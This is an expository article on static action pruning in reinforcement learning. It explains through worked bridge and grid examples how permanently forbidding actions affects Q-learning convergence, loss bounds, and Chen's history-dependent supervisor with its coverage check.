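# Static action pruning in reinforcement learning: how permanently forbidding actions can hide the best policy

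## Forbidding actions while an agent learns: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program, called the agent, is in some situation (a state), takes an action, receives a number (a reward) and moves to another state. It isn't told which action would have been best, so it has to work that out from the rewards, and it receives rewards only for the actions it takes.

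Action pruning removes some of the actions an agent can take in a state. A designer might forbid a robot to drive near a staircase, or remove hopeless moves from a game so that the agent has less to search through. If the ban is permanent, the agent gathers no evidence about the forbidden action, so if the best policy uses that action, the agent cannot discover that policy. But some actions do damage that later learning cannot repair, and banning them is the obvious way to prevent it. Theorems on pruning mostly describe how it can make the agent perform worse, although most experimenters who use it report that it helps.

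### A problem with two states

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state and a rule for the reward, where the last two depend only on the current state and the action the agent takes there. This one is about as small as such a problem can be while still showing the difficulty:

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q-value |
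|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | safe | 1 | the episode ends | 1 |
| s0 | bridge | 0 | the agent moves to s1 | 9 |
| s1 | cross | 10 | the episode ends | 10 |
| s1 | back | 0 | the episode ends | 0 |

An episode is one run from s0 to an ending. In s0 the agent can take a small reward immediately, or get nothing now and perhaps a large reward one step later. A discount factor γ makes the two comparable by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps in the future by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 for crossing is worth 9 in s0. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total reward finite when the interaction could run for ever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner.

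A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where R(s,a) is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. The last column of the table follows from it. Crossing is worth 10 and turning back 0, so the bridge is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the best policy takes the bridge and then crosses.

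Anyone who knows the rewards and the transitions can do this sum on paper. The learning agent does not know them. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, replaces the sum with a table of estimates that starts anywhere (at zero, say) and changes a little after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the old estimate in the table. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one. When the episode ends there is no next state, so the term with γ drops out. Only the entry for the action just taken changes, so an action the agent never takes keeps its initial estimate, a fact central to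 most of the dispute over pruning.

### Keeping every action possible

Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent takes the safe action first. The estimate for the safe action rises to 0.5. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will then take the safe action in every later episode. The estimate for that action climbs towards 1, while the estimate for the bridge stays at 0 because the agent never tries it.

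Two trips over the bridge would correct this. On the first, the estimate for crossing rises to 5, but the bridge's estimate stays at 0 because the values for s1 were still 0 when it was updated. On the second, the bridge's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is already more than the safe action's estimate can ever reach. So the agent needs some reason to occasionally take the action that looks worse.

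The simplest method is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all n actions, so each action has a chance of at least ε/n. *Learning to Play* (2026) instead picks at random among only the other actions, and calls any policy that gives every action a positive probability "soft". The rule is crude and can be slow. With ε = 0.1 and the safe action estimated highest, the agent takes the bridge in about one episode in 20. If the tie in s1 always goes to turning back, it then crosses only one time in 20, so a full crossing happens in about one episode in 400. The agent completes longer chains of such steps even less often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the number of samples ε-greedy exploration needs is exponential in the horizon (the number of steps that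 matter), but polynomial for strategies that aim their experiments at what is still uncertain.

The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration, takes account of how bad an action looks:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}.$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly softmax favours the action with the highest estimated value. Near zero the rule is almost greedy, and at high values it is almost uniform. A table in *Reinforcement Learning* compares softmax with ε-greedy for two actions. With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy picks the worse action with probability 0.05, whether its estimated value is 0.2 or 8 points lower. Softmax with τ = 1 picks it with probability 0.45 when the gap is 0.2. When the gap is 8, the table gives 0.00, which is rounded from about 0.0003, or one try in 3,000.

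In adaptive exploration, the agent tries poor-looking actions less and less often but never stops. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) restates two conditions for this from earlier convergence proofs for SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Each action must occur infinitely often in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, and the agent must become greedy in the limit. To meet the first condition, the probabilities of taking the action on the first visit, the second visit and so on must add up to infinity. For example, if the agent chooses at random with probability ε = 1/i on the i-th visit to a state with two actions, the chances of taking the worse-looking one are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. If ε is 1/i² instead, every chance is still positive, but they add up to about 0.82, so on average the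 agent tries the action less than once in an endless run.

Exploration is persistent if every action in every state keeps a high enough probability that the agent tries it infinitely often in the limit. This is a property of the behaviour policy, the rule the agent follows while it learns, and not of the policy it ends up with. Q-learning allows the two policies to differ. The data may come from an ε-greedy rule or even from human demonstrations, and the estimates still track the best policy as long as the data keep covering every action.

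### What a ban changes

Static pruning assigns each state s a fixed set P(s) of permitted actions. On every visit to s, the behaviour policy gives probability zero to any action outside P(s). Authors often write this map as a table of zeros and ones over state-action pairs, but they differ on what a 1 means. A 1 keeps the action in *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) but prunes it in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017).

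Lowering an action's probability from one in 3,000 to zero eliminates about 335 tries over a million visits. No setting of ε or τ brings the action back, because the agent now explores only within P(s). Peter C. Y. Chen (2023) writes in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* that static pruning "breaks persistent exploration", and that the agent may therefore find only policies that are worse than the best one.

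The first half of that claim is nearly true by definition, since a sum of zeros cannot be infinite. The second half is only a possibility, because banning an action that the best policy does not need does no harm in the end. Chen's paper, a single-author preprint, goes too far in describing the pruning in "essentially all" the methods it surveys as static, since the survey includes reward shaping, where a designer alters the rewards and leaves every action open.

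Chen proposes dynamic pruning, which forbids an action in a given state on some visits and allows it on others. In Chen's example, a wheeled robot has a motor-drive fault that makes it likely to break down after two right turns in a row. The rule "no second right turn" bars the robot from turning right at a given spot if it has just turned right to get there, but not if it arrived by another route. Every action at that spot may then still be tried, and Chen gives an exact condition for this in known, deterministic environments. Random masking can have a similar effect. One of the baselines in *Knowing What Not to Do* (2024) masks a random 30 per cent of each agent's available actions every time it chooses, so an action masked on one visit can be available on the next.

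Often the designer chooses which actions to forbid, using a rule of thumb. In the inventory problem of *Knowing What Not to Do*, for example, the agent can only order between half and twice a reference quantity. Abel and colleagues gave the job to a human overseer who watches the agent and steps in, though a program played the human in their experiments. A safety rule and a model of the environment can also be used to build a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Bans can also come from the learning process. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023), on critical care, uses a first phase to shorten a list of 25 treatments before the main learning stage.

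There are several reasons to forbid actions. Safety is the most obvious, and speed is probably the most common in games. A third is to work around faulty hardware, as with the ban on the second right turn of Chen's robot, which isn't meant to improve learning.

It also matters whether the ban acts before or after the agent chooses. An action mask removes an option beforehand, while the overseer described by Abel and colleagues steps in afterwards. In their grid of cells with lava pits, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering lava. When the agent picks a move into lava, the overseer blocks the move, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent therefore collects data on the forbidden action, but those data only reflect the overseer's penalty. If the overseer had mistaken a harmless cell for lava, the agent could not discover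 the error however often it tried the move.

The literature uses the word "dynamic" loosely. Abel and colleagues describe action pruning as "dynamically removing actions", and their overseer can wait to see which states come up before deciding on a ban. But they also show that their protocol never allows a pruned action again in the same state, so bans imposed during learning are permanent. *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar arrangement for text-based games, in which the agent draws up its list of permitted verbs at episode 10 and keeps to it for the rest of training. Such a ban is not static from the start, since the agent may have tried the action before it was banned. But it can have done so only finitely many times, so the ban still ends persistent exploration.

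"Dynamic" can also describe a restriction that varies with the situation, as in *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with avoiding obstacles. A restriction that varies in this way can still be static. In *Knowing What Not to Do*, the agent at a road junction may choose only from the four actions with the highest "pressure", a measure of the traffic. If the state includes that traffic, the same state always allows the same four actions, and the agent never tries the others in that state.

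### Three yardsticks

Whether a ban has done harm depends on what one compares the result with. The unrestricted optimum is the best policy when no action is forbidden; in the bridge problem it is worth 9. The restricted optimum is the best policy that uses only permitted actions. Abel and colleagues write its value as a Bellman equation in which the maximum runs over the permitted set alone:

$$V_P(s) = \max_{a \in P(s)} \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_P(s')\right],$$

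with T(s,a,s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. This value can never exceed the unrestricted one, and the two are equal in every state only if some optimal policy survives the pruning. A learner may do all that the permitted actions allow and still lose by the wider comparison. *β-DQN* (2025) contains a related proof, that learning updates masked to the actions an agent has explored converge to the best value attainable within them.

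The best safe policy is the highest-reward policy that meets a stated safety requirement, and it may differ from both of the others. Suppose the bridge may collapse and the requirement is never to step onto it. The best safe policy is then worth 1, and banning the bridge loses no reward that a safe policy could have earned. If the requirement only rules out turning back halfway, the best safe policy crosses and is worth 9, so the same ban loses 8 points with no gain in safety. Chen measures loss against the best policy when safety is ignored, so a policy can be sub-optimal in Chen's sense and still be the best safe one.

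Many experiments use none of these measures and instead compare two learners after the same amount of training. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which used the bomb-laying game Pommerman, agents with a pruning module learned to beat motionless opponents, while agents without one had not won a game after five days. This is good evidence that pruning made learning possible, but the comparison doesn't measure how far the pruned agents were from the best possible play.

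## The mathematical case that a permanent ban can hide the best policy

Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Taking the action with the highest estimate in each state then gives the best unrestricted policy. A permanent ban breaks the first condition, because the agent can't try a banned action infinitely often. For any given ban, though, one can still calculate what the agent will learn and how much reward it will miss.

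### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the full proof of a result that Watkins had outlined in his thesis three years earlier. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. Let α_i(s,a) be the step size the agent uses the i-th time it takes action a in state s, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If

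$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a) = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a)^2 < \infty \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

then every estimate Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1.

The first condition keeps the steps large enough for an estimate to reach the right value from any starting point. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the randomness in the rewards to average out. The choice α_i = 1/(i+1) satisfies both, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit while the squares add up to about 0.64. A constant step size of 0.5 fails the second condition, but this does no harm in the bridge problem because nothing there is random.

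The requirement on visits is easy to miss because it is implicit in the first sum. Every step size is below 1, so if the agent takes an action only 50 times, its step sizes add up to less than 50. The sum can be infinite only if the agent takes the action infinitely many times. Watkins and Dayan call this requirement "the most important condition", and add that in a random environment no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

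### Where the proof uses the visits

The proof describes a card game. After every step, the agent writes the state, action, reward, next state and step size on a card and puts it on top of a deck. The bottom card holds the table's initial estimates. To play action a in state s, the player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both and flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate for the current state and action, and the game ends.

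Watkins and Dayan show that the best expected score in this game is exactly the current entry in the Q-learning table. They then show that the game becomes a more and more faithful copy of the real environment as the deck grows, so the table entries must approach the true Q-values. This second part depends on the visits. If the agent has tried an action k times, the search for a matching card gets all the way to the bottom with probability

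$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-\alpha_i).$$

With α_i = 1/(i+1), this product is 1/(k+1), so the initial estimate still has a weight of 1 per cent after 99 tries and reaches zero weight only in the limit. If the agent has never tried an action, it has no rewards to average in, so the initial estimate keeps its full weight. If an action is banned after 99 tries, its estimate permanently retains 1 per cent of the initial value, along with any sampling error from those 99 rewards.

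*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) lists several later proofs. The most useful one for pruning is by Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, who treats Q-learning as a noisy way of solving the equation Q = F(Q), where F(Q) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Discounting makes F a contraction, which means that for any two tables Q and Q′,

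$$\max_{s,a} |F(Q)(s,a) - F(Q')(s,a)| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |Q(s,a) - Q'(s,a)|.$$

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and every entry is within 10 of its true value. If the agent keeps updating an entry, its error eventually falls to about 9 or less. Once every entry's error is that small, further updates reduce the errors to about 8.1 or less, and so on towards zero. But an entry that the agent never updates can stay 10 away from its true value, and then any entry that depends on it may stay 9 away.

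Tsitsiklis also points out that the earlier proof implicitly fixes the step sizes for each pair in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses what it has learned to decide what to try next. His own proof covers such an agent, but still requires infinitely many updates of every pair.

### Learners that evaluate their own behaviour

SARSA differs from Q-learning only in using the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in the next state, instead of the highest estimate there. It is therefore an on-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory mistakes. If ε stays at 0.1 in the bridge problem, the agent turns back by accident in one of every 20 visits to s1, so SARSA values the bridge at 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 instead of 9.

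This doesn't change the decision in s0, but it can change decisions elsewhere. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states. If the agent never explores, one action has a value of 75.8 and another has a value of 74.9. If it explores half of the time, the first action's value falls to 58.6 and the second's to 58.8, so the second becomes the better choice.

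An on-policy learner therefore has to become greedy in the limit while still trying every action infinitely often. Singh and colleagues call this condition "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, and prove that SARSA then converges to the true Q-values and to an optimal policy. No schedule for reducing ε can meet the condition for an action under a permanent ban, because the agent never takes it however large ε is. (Singh and colleagues reserve the term "persistent exploration" for exploration that never fades. In the wider sense, which only requires infinitely many tries, GLIE behaviour is persistent too.)

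### What the agent learns under a ban

Suppose now that the designer fixes the permitted sets P(s) and that the Q-learning update respects them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in P(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The entries for forbidden actions no longer affect anything, so the agent is doing ordinary Q-learning in a smaller problem without those actions. The convergence theorem also covers this problem. Watkins and Dayan mention in a note that their result extends to action sets that differ from state to state, and Tsitsiklis gives every state its own action set. So if each state keeps at least one action, and the agent tries every permitted action infinitely often, the estimates converge to the Q-values of the smaller problem, and the policy that follows from them is the restricted optimum. If the ban makes some states unreachable, the agent doesn't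 learn their values, but it doesn't need them.

Chen warns that a permanent ban may keep Q-values from converging to their "intrinsic optimums", meaning their values in the unrestricted problem. The Q-values still converge, but possibly to different values. The learning curve rises and flattens out as it would in a successful run, so a designer can't detect a bad ban by checking whether learning has settled.

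The same theorem can also support a ban. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If the filter blocks only the actions it must block to keep the agent safe, the best policy under the filter is also the best of all safe policies. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter filter may reduce performance.

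In the bridge problem there are four actions that one could ban, and the effects are easy to calculate:

| Ban | Value of safe | Value of bridge | Best choice in s0 | Value of s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 9 | bridge | 9 |
| safe, in s0 | – | 9 | bridge | 9 |
| back, in s1 | 1 | 9 | bridge | 9 |
| bridge, in s0 | 1 | – | safe | 1 |
| cross, in s1 | 1 | 0 | safe | 1 |

Banning the bridge leaves only the safe action, and the value of s0 drops from 9 to 1. Banning the crossing lowers the value of s0 by the same amount, but the cause is harder to find. The agent can still step onto the bridge, and occasionally does while exploring, but from there it can only turn back and collect nothing. The value of the bridge falls from 9 to 0, and the safe action becomes the best choice in s0, where the designer banned nothing. Someone who inspected s0 afterwards would find two permitted actions,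 plenty of data on both and a correct preference for the safe one. To find the mistake, they would have to look in s1, a state that the final policy never visits.

A ban can hide the best policy however far away the forbidden action is. If the action lay k steps further on, its effect on the value of the bridge would be multiplied by γ^k, but it might still change the decision.

### When the update ignores the ban

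A programmer can easily apply a ban where the agent picks actions but forget to apply it where the agent updates its table. The update then takes the maximum over all actions, including forbidden ones, so every value the agent learns may depend on entries it can never correct.

Suppose the designer has banned the crossing and its entry in the table starts at 20. Optimistic starting values like this are often used to encourage exploration. Without the ban, the agent would cross, receive 10 and lower its estimate, but with the ban the estimate stays at 20. The first time the agent steps onto the bridge, the update target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. With a step size of 0.5, the bridge's estimate rises from 0 to 9, 13.5 and 15.75 over the first three updates and converges to 18. The safe action's estimate never exceeds 1, so the agent goes onto the bridge in every episode, turns back and earns 0 when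 it could have earned 1.

This is worse than the restricted optimum, and longer training strengthens the agent's mistaken preference. Even an accurate starting value can cause the problem. If the entry for crossing started at 10, its true value, the bridge would look worth 9 and the agent would still receive no reward. This happens because the update assumes the agent can take forbidden actions. In effect, the agent solves a different problem, in which each forbidden action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value in the table.

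Starting every entry at zero hides the fault in this example because no permitted action is worth less than zero. The fault appears when every step is penalized. If a robot loses a point for each move until it reaches its goal, all its permitted moves have negative values, and a forbidden move that stays at zero looks better than any of them.

A similar problem can arise when programmers apply a mask by multiplication. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, explain that practitioners often set the rewards or transitions of invalid actions to zero because graphics processors work best on tables of uniform shape. In their model, an invalid action leads to an absorbing state with reward 0 and all other rewards are between 0 and 1, so no permitted action can be worth less than an invalid one. If rewards were negative, invalid actions would be worth more than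 permitted ones, and the agent would prefer them unless they were excluded when taking the maximum.

Restricting the maximum to P(s′) fixes this fault. SARSA does not need the fix because it uses the value of the next action the agent takes, which is always permitted.

### How large the loss can be

If a ban removes the best action in some state but leaves a nearly equal one, the agent loses only a little each time it visits that state. These small losses can add up over many steps.

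Let V*(s) be the value of state s in the unrestricted problem, that is, the highest Q*(s,a) over all actions. Suppose that every state s keeps a permitted action b(s) with

$$Q^*(s,b(s)) \ge V^*(s) - d.$$

Then the restricted optimum is worth at least V*(s) − d/(1 − γ) in every state.

To prove it, consider the policy that always takes b(s), and let W(s) be its value. This policy uses only permitted actions, so the restricted optimum is worth at least W(s). By the definition of the two values,

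$$W(s) = R(s,b(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')],$$

$$V^*(s) \le d + Q^*(s,b(s)) = d + R(s,b(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')].$$

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the reward:

$$V^*(s) - W(s) \le d + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') - W(s')].$$

Let L be the largest value of V*(s) − W(s) over all states. The right-hand side is at most d + γL for every s, so L ≤ d + γL, which gives L ≤ d/(1 − γ). The agent gives up at most d now, at most γd at the next step, at most γ²d at the one after, and so on, for a total of at most d/(1 − γ).

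With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10 times d, and with γ = 0.99 it is at most 100 times d. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a problem has a single state, the best action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the best permitted action gives 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the best value is 10 without the ban and 9 with it. The loss is 1, which equals the bound of 0.1/(1 − 0.9).

In the bridge problem, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. Banning the bridge leaves an action that is 8 points worse, so the bound is 80, but the agent loses the 8 points only once because the episode ends. For the ban on crossing, d is 10 and the bound is 100, while the actual loss is 10 in s1 and 8 in s0.

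The gap d is a difference in Q-values, which include later rewards as well as the immediate one. A designer who pruned actions by immediate reward alone would ban the bridge, because its immediate reward is 0 and the safe action's is 1, even though the bridge's Q-value is 8 higher. Designers rarely know the true Q-values before training, so the bound is more useful for understanding how losses build up than for certifying a particular ban. Bans based on estimated values add further errors. *What can I do here?* (2020) contains a related bound for agents that plan with a model learned from data that covers only some state-action pairs.

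### When a ban costs nothing

A ban preserves the optimal value in every state if and only if it leaves at least one optimal action in each. Setting d to zero proves the "if" direction. Conversely, if the restricted and unrestricted optimal values agree in every state, the best permitted action in each state achieves V*(s), so it is also optimal in the unrestricted problem. If the agent always starts in the same state, it is enough for the ban to permit one policy that is optimal from that state, even if it removes every optimal action in states that policy never visits.

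Persistent exploration is therefore sufficient for finding the best policy, but not necessary. Two of the bans in the table, forbidding the agent to turn back and removing the safe action, leave the best policy available. A designer who imposed both would leave only the bridge and the crossing, so the agent would follow the best policy from its first episode without learning anything.

This is consistent with Watkins and Dayan's remark that no method could manage with a weaker condition, because they had in mind a learner that knows only what it observes. A good ban gives the agent outside information, so it doesn't have to gather evidence about an action that someone has already correctly ruled out. The theorem also guarantees that the agent learns the exact value of every action in every state, which is more than most users need. To act well, an agent only has to know which action is best,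 and it can often get that right with poor estimates of the others. Singh and colleagues note that purely greedy learning, which has no guarantee, had produced the world's best backgammon program and strong systems for elevator control and space shuttle scheduling.

The safest actions to remove are those that can't achieve anything, such as opening a door where there is no door. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, separate such invalid actions from merely poor ones, which the agent should learn to avoid by itself. They assume that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, in which case masking it can't remove the best policy. This assumption is convincing for the missing door, but their definition of "invalid" also covers actions that break a hard safety constraint, and those may well earn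 the highest reward. Banning them can still be right, but the safety requirement has to justify it.

### Why more training cannot repair a wrong ban

In one version of the bridge problem, crossing gives a reward of 10, as before. In another, it gives 0. If a ban stops the agent from ever crossing, it observes the same things in both versions, however long it trains. Any learning algorithm must therefore treat the two versions alike, even though crossing is the best choice in the first and the safe action is the best choice in the second.

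More training only brings the agent closer to the restricted optimum, and a better optimiser gets it there faster. A larger neural network can represent more complicated policies, but all of them still give the forbidden action a probability of zero. After training on many similar bridges, a network might correctly predict that the forbidden one is worth crossing too, but the agent couldn't act on the prediction or check it. The convergence theorem also wouldn't apply to the network, because it assumes that values are stored in a table. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

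Watkins and Dayan point out that their theorem doesn't require the steps an agent learns from to be consecutive, so an agent could learn the value of crossing from the records of another agent that was free to cross. It would still need someone to lift the ban before it could use what it learned.

Permanently banning an action is different from learning to choose it less often. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Each action has a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An action's logit rises when the action does better than the agent's current average and falls when it does worse. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn work through a case with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.5. The probability of the better action starts at 0.5, rises to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88 within four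 episodes, and approaches 1.

At that point the worse action still has a probability of 0.12. If its reward now rose to 2, the agent would try it after about eight episodes on average and get more reward than expected, and the same update rule would raise the action's probability to 0.27. If the designer had masked the action, the agent would never discover the higher reward, because the action's probability would be exactly zero and, as Zabounidis and colleagues note, it would contribute nothing to the gradient.

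In practice the difference can be very small. Zabounidis and colleagues study an action that is useless in all the states the agent has visited so far but essential in one that it has yet to reach. In their example, the agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". Every update in the corridor lowers the logit for "descend", and because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the logit at the staircase falls as well. They prove that after T updates the probability of descending at the staircase is at most

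$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where n is the number of actions and K_T is the total downward push so far. With four actions and a push of 0.01 per update, the probability after 1,000 updates is at most about one in 88,000.

The proof assumes that the policy is linear and that the network's internal features at the staircase resemble those in the corridor. The researchers measured correlations between 0.4 and 0.8 in deep networks. This supports the assumption about features, but it doesn't show their claim that the bound is tight in practice.

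The usual defence is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues show that with a bonus of weight β the probability can't fall below

$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where r_max is the largest reward. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, this is about one in 22,000, which an agent might manage. With β = 0.1 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and no one will ever run an agent long enough to see it take that action. Here the guarantee of continued exploration is true but useless.

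In this situation, a correct mask helps the agent explore. If it forbids "descend" in the corridor, updates there no longer lower the action's probability, so the agent can still try it on reaching the staircase. This static ban does no harm because there is nothing to descend in the corridor. If the mask also mistakenly forbade "descend" at the staircase, the agent would never get down.

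## Bans that depend on how a state was reached

Some actions are risky only when taken in a certain order. Chen's rule for the robot with the faulty motor drive forbids a right turn only immediately after another right turn. The robot may therefore still be able to try every action in every state, depending on the rule and the layout of the environment.

### The supervisor and its condition

Chen describes the environment as a deterministic automaton, G. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and at least one goal, and a table that gives the next state for every state and action. An episode runs from the start to a goal. Since nothing is random, the actions taken so far determine which state the agent is in.

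The rule is a set L of allowed action sequences. If a sequence is in L, all its prefixes must be too. A second automaton, H, must recognise the sequences in L using finite memory. For the rule "no two rights in a row", H needs two memory states, one for when the last move was right and one for everything else.

The supervisor runs H alongside the agent. After the sequence l, it permits

$$\Pi(l) = \{a : la \in L\},$$

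where la is l followed by the action a. The behaviour policy then picks from this set and gives every action in it a positive probability. None of this requires a model of the environment, because H follows only the actions.

The designer needs a model to check whether the agent can still try every action in every non-goal state. Chen says that L covers G if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, L contains both a sequence l that leads from the start to s and the sequence la, which is l followed by a. The theorem is that every state-action pair has a positive chance of occurring in an episode if and only if L covers G.

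To prove this, suppose L covers G, and take any s and a. Some allowed sequence leads to s and continues with a. The supervisor permits each action in that sequence, because every beginning of an allowed sequence is itself allowed. The behaviour policy gives each of these finitely many actions a positive probability, so the whole sequence has a positive probability. Conversely, if no allowed sequence leads to s and continues with a, the supervisor forbids a on every visit to s, which is equivalent to a static ban on a in s.

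L usually contains infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check coverage by listing them. Chen instead combines the two automata into a product, whose states are pairs (h, s) of a memory state and an environment state. Starting from the initial pair, the designer finds every pair the agent can reach. For each environment state s, the designer then collects the actions that H permits in any reachable pair containing s:

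$$\bigcup_{h\,:\,(h,s)\ \text{reachable}} \Gamma_H(h) = A.$$

Here Γ_H(h) is the set of actions permitted in memory state h, and A is the set of all actions. If the equation holds for every non-goal state s, L covers G. Chen proves only this direction, but the converse is just as easy to prove. If an allowed sequence leads to s and continues with a, it also leads the product to some pair (h, s) in which a is permitted. The check therefore determines whether L covers G, and the computation it requires grows only with the number of pairs.

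### Two grids

Chen tries the check on a grid of 16 cells. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach cell 15. It can move up, right, down or left, and a move into the border leaves it where it is.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

Under the first rule, the agent may not move right twice in a row. Under the second, it may move right only straight after moving down. For cell 1, the product gives the following:

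| Rule | Last move before choosing in cell 1 | Permitted in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No two rights in a row | right | up, down, left |
| No two rights in a row | any other | all four |
| Right only straight after down | any except down | up, down, left |
| Right only straight after down | down | cannot occur |

Under the first rule, an agent that moves right from cell 0 to cell 1 can't immediately move right again. It can still reach cell 2 by going down to 4, right to 5, up to 1 and then right. It could also move right to 1, push up against the border, which resets the memory without changing cells, and then move right. The agent can get around the ban in similar ways elsewhere, so it can reach every cell in the grid. Of the 32 pairs of memory state and cell, 28 can occur. The other four would require a right move that ends in the left-hand column.

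The rule still slows exploration. An agent that chooses uniformly among its permitted actions begins an episode with the four-move route once in 192 episodes and with the three-move route once in 48. Without the rule, it would begin with two moves right once in 16.

Under the second rule, the agent can never move right in the top row, because it would have to arrive there by moving down and there is no row above. It can still move right in the bottom row by first pushing down against the border. The rule makes four of the 60 state-action pairs impossible (right in cells 0, 1, 2 and 3), so it fails the check.

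### What failing the check costs

Chen gives the grids no rewards, so the check alone doesn't show how much reward the agent loses under the second rule. Suppose, as an addition to Chen's example, that every step gives a reward of −1. The shortest way from cell 0 to cell 15 takes six steps, three right and three down. One such path is down, right, down, right, down, right, and it obeys the second rule. The agent can therefore earn as much reward as it could without any ban.

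Moving down is an optimal first step from every cell in the top row, so a ban on right leaves an optimal action in each of them. If the learning update excludes the four missing pairs, Q-learning therefore still finds the correct value of every other pair.

The same rule fails if the update includes the impossible entries. Suppose all estimates start at zero. The entries for right in the top row stay at zero, while every other entry becomes negative. When training ends and the designer removes the supervisor, a greedy agent with fixed estimates chooses right in cell 0. It moves to cells 1, 2 and 3, and then pushes against the right-hand border forever.

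The error also spreads downwards, because reaching the top row now appears to end all penalties. In six of the cells below it (4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9), going up has a higher estimated value than heading for the goal. Keeping the supervisor on doesn't help, because the permitted actions with the highest estimated values in cell 0 are up and left, and both leave the agent in cell 0 with the same choice. This is the unmasked-maximum fault again, and a designer who assumed that a history-dependent rule leaves every action open wouldn't think to look for it.

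### Where the guarantee runs out

The check's most obvious limit is that it requires a known environment. Chen acknowledges this and suggests teaching as an application, where an expert with a full model restricts what a student agent may try. The same search through pairs (h, s) also works in a random environment if the designer knows which transitions have a positive probability, because it only matters whether a pair can occur. But many people use reinforcement learning because they don't know the transitions. They can still run the supervisor, but they can't tell whether it permits enough.

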